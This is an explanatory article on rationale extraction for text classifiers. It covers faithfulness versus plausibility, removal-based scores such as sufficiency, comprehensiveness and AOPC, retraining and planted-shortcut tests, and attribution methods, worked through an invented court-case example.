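# Rationale extraction for text classifiers: faithfulness and the effect of regularisation

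## What a rationale is and what makes it faithful

Rationale extraction is a set of methods in natural language processing for explaining the decisions of text classifiers, which are programs that sort documents into fixed categories, or labels. A classifier might label film reviews "positive" or "negative", for instance, or court cases "violation" or "no violation" of a right. Many current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision by reading those settings. A rationale is the part of the document (some of its words, sentences or paragraphs) that a method presents as the reason for the decision. A reader can easily check that the rationale appears in the document, but it is much harder to establish whether the classifier relied on it.

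The term "rationale" first referred to a person's reasons for choosing a label. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that people who label training documents should also highlight the passages that justify the label, and they called those passages rationales. One of the three marked 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine rationales per review. The team then made copies of each review with a rationale deleted and trained the classifier to score the original more confidently than the copies. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. These rationales recorded what a person thought was important, but they did not explain the classifier.

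In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to select rationales without any human-marked rationales in its training data. In their example, a beer review gives a high rating for appearance, and the system should select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and predict the rating from that phrase alone. They required a rationale to be short and coherent, and to yield nearly the same prediction as the full text. This change made the rationale a claim about how the model makes its prediction, which can be false.

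### Tokens, probabilities and masks

An invented paragraph from a court case, set in an imaginary country, will serve as an example:

> Police in Norvia arrested the applicant on 3 May. He spent eleven months in custody. No judge reviewed his detention. He now lives with his sister.

The classifier predicts whether the court found a violation of the applicant's rights. Software first splits the paragraph into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and sometimes pieces of words. If every word, number and full stop counts as one token, the paragraph has 30 tokens, x₁ to x₃₀. The classifier uses these tokens to compute a probability for each label, say 0.90 for "violation" and 0.10 for "no violation", and predicts the label with the highest probability. The 0.90 measures the classifier's confidence, which may differ from the share of such predictions that are right.

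A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks each token as selected (1) or not selected (0). To offer the third sentence as the rationale, a method outputs a mask with ones at positions 18 to 23 and zeros elsewhere. The other 24 tokens form the complement, which is the input with the rationale removed. A mask can also mark larger units, such as sentences, and the same selection from the four sentences is then (0, 0, 1, 0). Any list of ones and zeros of the right length is a valid mask, even one drawn at random, so a mask's validity is not evidence that the selected text affected the prediction.

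### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers still use these definitions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) both take the distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg.

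Suppose that replacing "Norvia" with the name of another country lowers the court classifier's probability of a violation from 0.90 to 0.35, while deleting the sentence about the judge lowers it only to 0.89. The single word "Norvia" is then a largely faithful rationale, and a developer would need it to repair the classifier. No lawyer would find it convincing, though, since a country's name is no ground for finding a violation. The rationale "No judge reviewed his detention" is convincing but unfaithful, and it would reassure a lawyer about a classifier that is actually reacting to the applicant's country.

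Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reasoned. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports something close to the opposite case, in which explanations are faithful but unconvincing. The study extracted rationales from a classifier that reads the facts of human rights cases. The better of its two main methods did well on automatic measures of faithfulness, but a lawyer found most of the rationales unconvincing, and many were broken snippets such as "stated that, based".

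Plausibility also varies with the reader. In the film review study, one annotator highlighted four passages as reasons for calling a review positive, and a colleague partly highlighted the same passages as reasons for calling it negative. One of the passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

Jacovi and Goldberg derive rules for testing faithfulness from these definitions. A test should not use human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. It also should not measure whether explanations help users make better decisions. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, even though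 none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on.

### How faithful, and to what claim

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that the two will diverge on some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample will therefore nearly always find one, and a yes-or-no test would reject every method. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, down to a single document. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. In the court example, "Norvia" accounts for much of the prediction but not for the remaining 0.35. If changing "eleven months" as well lowered the probability to 0.10, a rationale with both phrases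 would be more faithful than the country's name alone. Jacovi and Goldberg left the question of how to measure these degrees to others.

One obstacle is that a model's "reasoning process" has no agreed description. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three unproved assumptions, none of which they necessarily endorse:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
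- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Explanations that mark parts of a text rely on the last of these assumptions, which can fail because a word's contribution may depend on its neighbours. In "No judge reviewed his detention", the word "No" has no legal meaning by itself, but removing it reverses the sentence's meaning.

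Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify another gap in the definition. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a mask could mean either that the prediction depends on the selected text or that the selected text is enough to support the prediction. Suppose that, for a different classifier, the eleven months in custody and the missing judicial review are each enough for a confident "violation". The sentence about the judge is then sufficient for the prediction, but the prediction does not depend on it, because the months in custody would be enough without it. Researchers test dependence with a comprehensiveness score and support with a sufficiency score, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same two rationales in opposite order. They argue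 that neither score is correct in general and that the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. That seems right for rationales, and it means that readers learn little from a report of "high faithfulness" unless they know which claim the researchers tested.

### Whether the text bears on the label

Faithfulness concerns how the selected text relates to the classifier, and plausibility concerns how it relates to a reader. Neither measures whether the text is related to the label in the world. Suppose the court found violations in nine out of ten Norvian cases. The word "Norvia" would then predict the outcome without being a legal ground for it. If the classifier had picked up the date "3 May" from a coincidence in its training data, a faithful rationale would have to include the date, even though it has no relation to the outcome. The missing judicial review may well be a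 genuine ground for a violation, whether or not the classifier uses it.

The difference matters most when the classifier is wrong. If the court found no violation, the classifier's score of 0.90 was a mistake, but the faithful rationale for it is still mostly "Norvia". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human-provided correct answers from tests of faithfulness, because those answers reflect people's views of what the model should do. For the same reason, a method that searches a document for whatever best predicts the true label may provide information about court cases but none about the classifier.

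### Explaining afterwards or selecting first

Researchers obtain rationales in two ways. Post-hoc extraction starts with a trained classifier that has read the whole paragraph. A separate procedure gives each token an attribution score, which estimates how much the token contributed to the prediction, and the highest-scoring tokens, perhaps the top 10%, commonly become the mask. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *UNIREX* that this leaves the classifier, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but it is uncertain whether the scores are right. In a select-then-predict model, a selector first chooses part of the text, and a predictor then classifies from that part alone. If the selector passes on only the third sentence, the predictor cannot have used the word "Norvia". For this reason, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*,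 call such rationales faithful by construction.

The guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector takes the whole text as input. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate this with an invented review whose author finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" by its length. A selector might classify the review as negative because "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in its training data, then pass only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor does use only that word, and a reader will find it a sensible reason, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to the word "rationale", which is still in use, because it suggests a human intention behind the selection that the model need not match.

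### Regularisation

Both the accuracy of a classifier and the look of its rationales depend on what its training rewards. Training adjusts the network's settings so as to lower a number called the loss. A common classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label: about 0.11 for a probability of 0.90, and about 0.69 for 0.50. A regulariser, or penalty, is a further term that favours some property besides correct labels:

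loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

The weight λ (lambda) is zero or a positive number, and the researcher usually fixes it before training. *Weight Decay*, in Dive into Deep Learning, describes the textbook case, in which the penalty is the sum of the squares of the network's weights and so discourages extreme values. Kang writes in *Regularization for Deep Learning* that regularisation is usually meant to reduce errors on new data rather than on the training data. Researchers who study rationales use it for other purposes. Lei and colleagues penalise long and scattered selections, and Chan and colleagues add separately weighted terms for faithfulness and plausibility.

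The size of λ can decide which model wins. Let the penalty be the share of the text that a model selects. Model A has a classification loss of 0.30 and selects half the text, while model B has a loss of 0.36 and selects a fifth:

- λ = 0.1: A scores 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = **0.35**, B scores 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.20 = **0.38**, so training prefers A.
- λ = 0.5: A scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = **0.55**, B scores 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.20 = **0.46**, so training prefers B.

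The preference flips at λ = 0.2, although neither model has changed. The researcher has only increased the penalty on selected text, and accepts a worse classification loss in exchange for a shorter rationale. The penalty also depends only on what its formula measures, so a selector that passes on one token out of 30 gets the same low penalty whether that token is the reason for its choice or a plausible-looking substitute.

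## Testing faithfulness by removing text

The most common way to test whether a prediction depends on a rationale is to delete part of the text, run the classifier again and measure how much the predicted probability changes.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into two scores that later studies widely adopted. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. The datasets' average document length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens. The benchmark uses the human markings to measure plausibility, but its two faithfulness scores compare only the classifier's own outputs.

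### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The researcher first runs the classifier on the full text and notes which label it predicts. Every probability in the formulas is the probability of that label, whether or not the label is correct:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(complement)

A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency, meaning the classifier's confidence falls little when it is given only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, meaning its confidence falls a lot when the rationale is removed. Either score can be negative. DeYoung and colleagues note that negative comprehensiveness would be odd for a real rationale, since it means that removing the rationale made the classifier more confident.

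Suppose a classifier's prediction for the Norvian paragraph depends mainly on the facts of the detention. An extraction method selects the second and third sentences as the rationale, which together contain 13 of the paragraph's 30 tokens.

| Input | Probability of "violation" |
|---|---|
| Full paragraph | 0.90 |
| Rationale: "He spent eleven months in custody. No judge reviewed his detention." | 0.84 |
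| Complement: "Police in Norvia arrested the applicant on 3 May. He now lives with his sister." | 0.55 |
| No text | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. This classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.50 even when it receives no text, so removing the entire paragraph lowers that probability by only 0.40. Removing the rationale alone produces most of that drop, so a comprehensiveness of 0.35 is high here, even though it looks mediocre on a scale that runs up to 1.

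Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, call that 0.40 the null difference and use it to rescale both scores:

null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(no text))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, sufficiency) ÷ null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, comprehensiveness) ÷ null difference

Carton and colleagues then limit both results to the range from 0 to 1. (Their sufficiency formula is longer but gives the same answer.) In the example, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.40 = 0.85, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.875. The formula also reverses the scale for sufficiency, so higher is now better for both measures.

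Normalising sufficiency changed the results for a dataset of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. Annotators highlight attacks, so a comment without one gets a rationale with few or no words. These rationales had excellent sufficiency before normalisation because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default, even when given no words. Normalisation showed that they were barely more informative than an empty rationale.

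The formulas become unstable for this kind of default label, though. If the court classifier gave "violation" a probability of 0.88 on no text, the null difference would be 0.02, and a shift of 0.01 in any measurement would move a normalised score by half the scale. If the classifier were at least as confident without text as with it, the null difference would be zero and the scores would be undefined.

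### Why one score is not enough

Comprehensiveness understates a rationale's importance when a text contains more evidence than the classifier needs, as when the long custody and the missing review are each enough for a "violation". Carton and colleagues found a real example, a comment with two insults of which the annotator marked only one. The marked insult alone fully supported the prediction, but deleting it gave a comprehensiveness of only 0.001.

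Sufficiency can also be very low for words that a person would consider a good rationale. In another example from Carton and colleagues, the classifier has to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. One says a man "sits" on a couch and the other says he is "laying" down on it, and the annotator marked those two words. Removing them gave a comprehensiveness of 0.999, but keeping only them gave a sufficiency of 0.002, on a version of the score where 1 is best. Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the classifier, which had not learned the rule a person would apply to the two words.

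Both scores also favour longer rationales. A rationale containing the whole document has a sufficiency of 0 and, after normalisation, scores a perfect 1 on both measures, even though it explains nothing. If one method selects 13 tokens and another selects 26, the second may score better only because it selected more. A fair comparison therefore has every method select the same number of tokens.

When a method gives every token an attribution score, DeYoung and colleagues choose which tokens to test in one of two ways. The first is to take the highest-ranked tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. The second is to take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, compute the faithfulness score each time and average the results, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).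 It measures how well a method ranks the tokens, which is slightly different from evaluating one particular mask.

Matching the lengths of rationales does not reveal whether they contain unnecessary words. To check for these, Carton and colleagues suggest dropping random tokens from a rationale, a few at a time, and tracking how its sufficiency and comprehensiveness decline. If sufficiency falls slowly, the classifier can do without some of the words, either because they are irrelevant or because they repeat each other's evidence. Comprehensiveness can distinguish the two cases. It falls slowly if the words are irrelevant, but quickly if each word returned to the rest of the text is enough to restore the prediction. By this check, the human rationales in three classification datasets, including film reviews, were mostly redundant.

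### The random baseline

A score also means little until it is compared with the score for randomly chosen words, because some classifiers lose confidence whichever words are removed and others hardly react to any removal. DeYoung and colleagues therefore ranked tokens randomly ten times and reported the average score beside the results of the methods they tested. The table gives their figures for attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that researchers often interpret as importance, and for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text.

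| Dataset | Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
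| | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the fact-checking data, attention has a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random words. On the sentence pairs, its sufficiency is worse than that of random words. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, where the classifier performed poorly, random words had a sufficiency of −0.026. That score would be excellent on film reviews, but on the trial reports it means only that the classifier's confidence scarcely depended on which words it received.

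In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared attribution methods with a random search, which draws many random masks, scores each one and keeps the best. They gave every method about the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. Random search beat LIME, the best of the attribution methods they tested, on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons. However, random search directly optimises the score used to compare the methods, so its better results are evidence of greater faithfulness only if that score is a good measure of faithfulness.

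### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

A more basic problem with removing text is that it creates inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. No court case in the training data consisted of two sentences about custody, so if the classifier's probability changes on such a fragment, the cause could be either the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform value, which reduced an object-recognition network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the original network failed because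 it had not been trained on such images.

Hase and colleagues agree that there is a problem but find the usual account of it unconvincing. They argue that the score unambiguously measures how one particular trained classifier responds when words are removed. Asking how it would have responded if the shortened text had been familiar, they say, means asking about a different classifier with different training. They object instead to how people interpret the score. Readers expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but when an input resembles nothing in that data, the response depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights.

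One example is a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, the researcher replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for missing text. The classifier never saw this symbol in training, so it could not have learned what to predict for it. Yet calculating every score involves subtracting the probability that the classifier gives for the mask token.

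The way words are removed also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways, including cutting them out, replacing them with the mask token and setting their embeddings to zero. On short film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with the mask token. Scores computed with different removal methods are therefore hard to compare.

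Their remedy is to train the classifiers on shortened texts as well, adding a copy of each document that keeps its label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words missing. Faithfulness scores also changed a lot. For rationales found by random search on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from about 0.56 to 0.32. On sentence pairs, sufficiency worsened from about −0.02 to 0.15.

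Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made good scores too easy to obtain, because it is easier to find fragments that push a classifier to extreme confidence if it has not been trained on fragments. This is probably part of the explanation, but a classifier trained on fragments may also have learned to use whatever evidence is left, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the earlier scores were sound. Training on fragments also changes the classifier, so it does not help someone who must explain one already in use. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove every influence of random initialisation either.

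*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a similar approach, in which the classifier trains on partly masked texts and the test then masks the most important tokens in steps, recalculating importance after each one. As an added safeguard, a separate check at every step tests whether the masked text still resembles the training data. An attribution method counts as faithful only if masking the tokens it ranks as most important hurts performance more than masking random tokens does.

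### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different reply, called ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"). The researcher uses an attribution method to rank the parts of every input in the training and test sets, overwrites the top-ranked share, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered data. Because these networks are trained on altered inputs, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information rather than from test inputs that look unlike the training data. For comparison, the researcher repeats the procedure with randomly chosen parts. A good attribution method should cause a larger loss of accuracy than random choice.

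One test of retraining after removal used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. It removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as the useless features were removed, so a worthless ranking would have passed the test. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed. In further tests with retraining on three large sets of photographs, several popular attribution methods did no better than random selection.

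A drawback of retraining is that the new network is not the one that produced the attribution scores. Suppose the original court classifier relied on "Norvia", and a faithful method ranks that word highest. The researcher deletes it from every case and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the length of custody instead and is just as accurate. Because accuracy has not fallen, the method appears to have found nothing, even though it was faithful to the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative, because it means the removed parts were very likely useful to the original network. In ROAR, a fall in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence for a method than the absence of a fall is against it.

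Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and reduced this problem of duplicate evidence. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", "great" might rank highest, but a classifier retrained with that word masked can still rely on "liked". Their recursive version recalculates the attribution scores with the retrained classifier before masking anything more. A faithful method should now rank "liked" highest, so the next round masks it. Each round masks a further 10% of the tokens, because retraining after every token would take too long.

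Madsen and colleagues applied the recursive test to four attribution methods, eight datasets and two types of network. They summarised each result as a percentage, where 0 means no better than random masking and 100 means that performance drops immediately to the level of a fully masked text. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. It scored 57% on sentence pairs with the RoBERTa network, but −14% on the same data with an older type of network. No method scored best in every case, and Madsen and colleagues recommend testing each method again on each new task and model.

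The recursive version still retrains the model, so it tests a type of network on a task rather than one particular classifier. It is also limited to models that take little enough compute to train many times. Masking can also leak the label. If a method masks "bad" wherever it supports a negative verdict, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and the next classifier can learn that "bad" means "positive". Madsen and colleagues attribute a slight rise in performance in one of their experiments to this leak. They argue that it can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

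A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. The finding matters most for images, where blur has an obvious meaning. ROAR might also favour text methods that spread their scores over neighbouring words, but that would need a separate experiment.

### Planting a known shortcut

The tests so far all infer what the classifier relied on from how it reacts to missing text. Another strategy is to design the test so that the researcher knows in advance what the classifier relies on. Contradictions between attribution methods prompted *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). For one sentence from a film review, one method ranked the name "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and another put it in the middle.

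Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial words into real datasets. In the simplest version, a made-up token, "#0" or "#1", appeared at a random place in the text and determined the label, regardless of the other words. In a harder version, the token determined the label only when a second special token was also present. In another, the order of two tokens determined the label. They added enough of these modified examples to make each dataset 20% larger. For the multi-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a classifier could not rely on the presence of just any special token.

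Before testing any attribution method, the researchers verified that the classifiers had learned to use the planted tokens. On texts where only these tokens determined the label, classifiers trained on the doctored data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance level. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions. On ordinary texts, the classifiers trained on doctored data lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average, so they still performed the original task almost as well. The researchers could then count how many of the top-ranked tokens were planted, and how far down the ranking a person would have to read to find them all.

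Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that earlier work had dismissed as simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. Configuration details also affected the results significantly, such as whether a method starts from the network's probabilities or the raw scores behind them.

Planting a shortcut is the most convincing of the tests for a narrow question, because the researcher knows the right answer. Madsen and colleagues consider it more valid than the other alternatives they reviewed, but point out that a classifier may behave quite differently on texts with a planted shortcut than on texts without one. A method that reliably finds a planted token such as "#1" can detect a single decisive token. This is weak evidence that it can explain a prediction about a court case, which may depend on dozens of words that each contribute a little.

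### Comparing one classifier with another

Removal scores have another weakness that appears only when researchers compare models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it with two small models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in model 1, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in model 2, so both models output 1.0. Because the models only add, the weights are the perfectly faithful attribution scores.

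Edin and colleagues remove the inputs one at a time, from the most to the least important, and average the fall in output:

- **Model 1:** the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75.
- **Model 2:** the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90.

The explanations are equally faithful, but model 2 scores better because it relies on fewer inputs. Training that merely makes a classifier rely on fewer words could raise its scores in the same way.

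How a model combines its evidence has an even stronger effect on comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either of a pair of inputs is enough, like the court classifier that needs only the long custody or the missing review, and another in which both are necessary. No ordering of the inputs can give the first model a comprehensiveness above 0.60, and none can give the second a comprehensiveness below 0.65, so the worst possible explanation of the second model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

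Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short business reviews, the highest attainable score averaged around 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so that a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and that text:

normalised AOPC = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

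For the two adding models this gives a comprehensiveness of 1 in both cases, as it should. The normalisation by Carton and colleagues would not have helped here. Both models fall from 1.0 to 0 when every input is gone, so the null difference is 1 and the scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90. It corrects for what a classifier predicts by default, and leaves differences in how classifiers combine evidence untouched. (Edin and colleagues also keep the original direction of sufficiency, so their normalised sufficiency is best when low.)

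In their experiments with twelve language models, normalisation often changed the order of the models but seldom the order of attribution methods within one model. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness comparisons before and after normalisation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods, where 1 means an identical order. Researchers can usually compare two methods on one classifier with the plain scores, as Namazov and colleagues do for court cases, using Carton and colleagues' version. However, a good result on one test does not guarantee agreement with another. Plain scores are less reliable for comparing two classifiers, even when these share a design and differ only in their random starting points.

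Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared models on unnormalised scores, and they think those conclusions may need another look. The warning also applies to research on penalties, because a classifier trained with a penalty and one trained without it are different models. An improvement in the unnormalised score could come from better explanations or from a shift in the score's limits.

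Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of removing the tokens, which is impractical for more than about a dozen. Edin and colleagues instead use a search that keeps only the most promising orders. Its running time grows with the square of the text's length, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a powerful processor. With this scaling, the search would take nearly twelve hours for a court document of 4,300 tokens, the average length in the balanced dataset that Namazov and colleagues used.

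## Extracting rationales from a classifier already trained

Post-hoc extraction leaves the classifier unchanged, so a developer can apply it to a system already in use. However, attribution scores are estimates, and different methods often disagree.

### From scores to a rationale

Once an attribution method has scored the tokens, the researcher sets a length K. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, describe two ways to select K tokens. "Top-K" takes the K highest-scoring tokens from anywhere in the text, and "contiguous" takes the K consecutive tokens with the highest total score.

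Suppose a method gives these scores to the middle of the Norvian paragraph, and no other token scores above 0.08:

| Token | eleven | months | in | custody | . | No | judge | reviewed | his | detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Let K be 6, a fifth of the paragraph. Top-K selects "eleven", "months", "custody", "No", "judge" and "detention", which leaves the reader to guess how the words fit together. The highest-scoring contiguous run is "eleven months in custody. No", with a total of 0.92, while the full sentence "No judge reviewed his detention." totals 0.64. The winning run ends one word into a new sentence because the scores contain no information about grammar. This can produce broken snippets like those that the lawyer in the study by Namazov and colleagues found unconvincing.

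Contiguous runs of words at least keep some context. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) argues that a rationale containing "good" should include the words around it even when none of them is "not", because only those words can confirm that "not" is absent.

Researchers have no generally accepted rule for choosing the rationale length, K. They often use 10% or 20% of the text, which can be too little when the text is short. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a rationale limited to 20% contained only "incredibly". When Chrysostomou and Aletras raised the limit to 40%, their method selected "incredibly dull".

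### How the scores arise

Attention weights set how much information the network takes from each of the other tokens when it processes a token. Researchers can use these weights directly as token scores, but they are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token counted for or against the label. A variant called scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that weight.

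Input × gradient works on a token's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent that token. It multiplies each number by the rate at which the prediction changes when that number changes slightly. For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, this gives the exact contribution of each input. The method can fail badly when the model's response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the function is flat, so the score is 2 × 0 = 0, although the input accounts for the entire output.

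Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to correct this. The method compares the input x with a blank input x′, which for text is often a set of embeddings filled with zeros. It moves from x′ to x in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i between x′ and x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores for all inputs always add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its output on x′. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per text.

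*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. LIME deletes random words from the text many times and records the classifier's probability for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words present. Copies closer to the original text count for more in the fit, and a limit on the number of words keeps the explanation short. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

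A linear model cannot describe every classifier, even for small changes to a single text. Suppose the classifier predicts "violation" if the text mentions either the long custody or the missing judicial review. Deleting one leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both changes it a lot. A linear model cannot reproduce this because it gives each mention a fixed weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when the classifier is highly non-linear near the text.

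### Why the methods disagree

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two values. The blank input is (0, 0) and the real input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the entire rise to the first value, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley method adds the values in every possible order and averages the change each one causes, which gives each value a half. Deleting either value alone brings the output back to 0, so scoring by deletion gives each a 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley method here seems somewhat subjective. The same difficulty would arise with a court classifier whose prediction depends on having both the long custody and the missing review.

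Implementation details also affect the results. Integrated gradients scores each number in a token's embedding, and the researcher must combine these scores into one per token. On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß obtained a comprehensiveness of 0.528 by adding the scores, but only 0.274 by using their overall size regardless of sign. Two results reported for "integrated gradients" on the same classifier could therefore differ by that much.

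LIME's explanations also depend on which words it randomly deletes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The number of samples also varies widely between studies. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one timing example, whereas Brinner and Zarrieß limited LIME to 50 per text.

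Because of these differences, researchers can't recommend one method for all cases. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that LIME gave more comprehensive rationales than scaled attention on reading comprehension questions, but less comprehensive ones on film review sentences. Namazov and colleagues found that the preferred scorer for court cases depended on the measure.

### Choosing a method for each text

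Chrysostomou and Aletras respond by letting the choice vary from one text to the next. Their procedure, called instance-specific selection, works as follows:

1. Score the tokens with every attribution method in a chosen set.
2. For each method, form candidate rationales of every length up to a maximum, in both the top-K and the contiguous version.
3. Mask each candidate, run the classifier on what remains, and measure how far its probabilities move from those for the full text.
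4. Keep the candidate that causes the largest change.

With six attribution methods and a maximum of 60 tokens, a 300-token text has 720 candidates. To save time, the researchers increased the length in steps of 2% of the text instead of one token at a time, which made the procedure about seven times faster on long texts.

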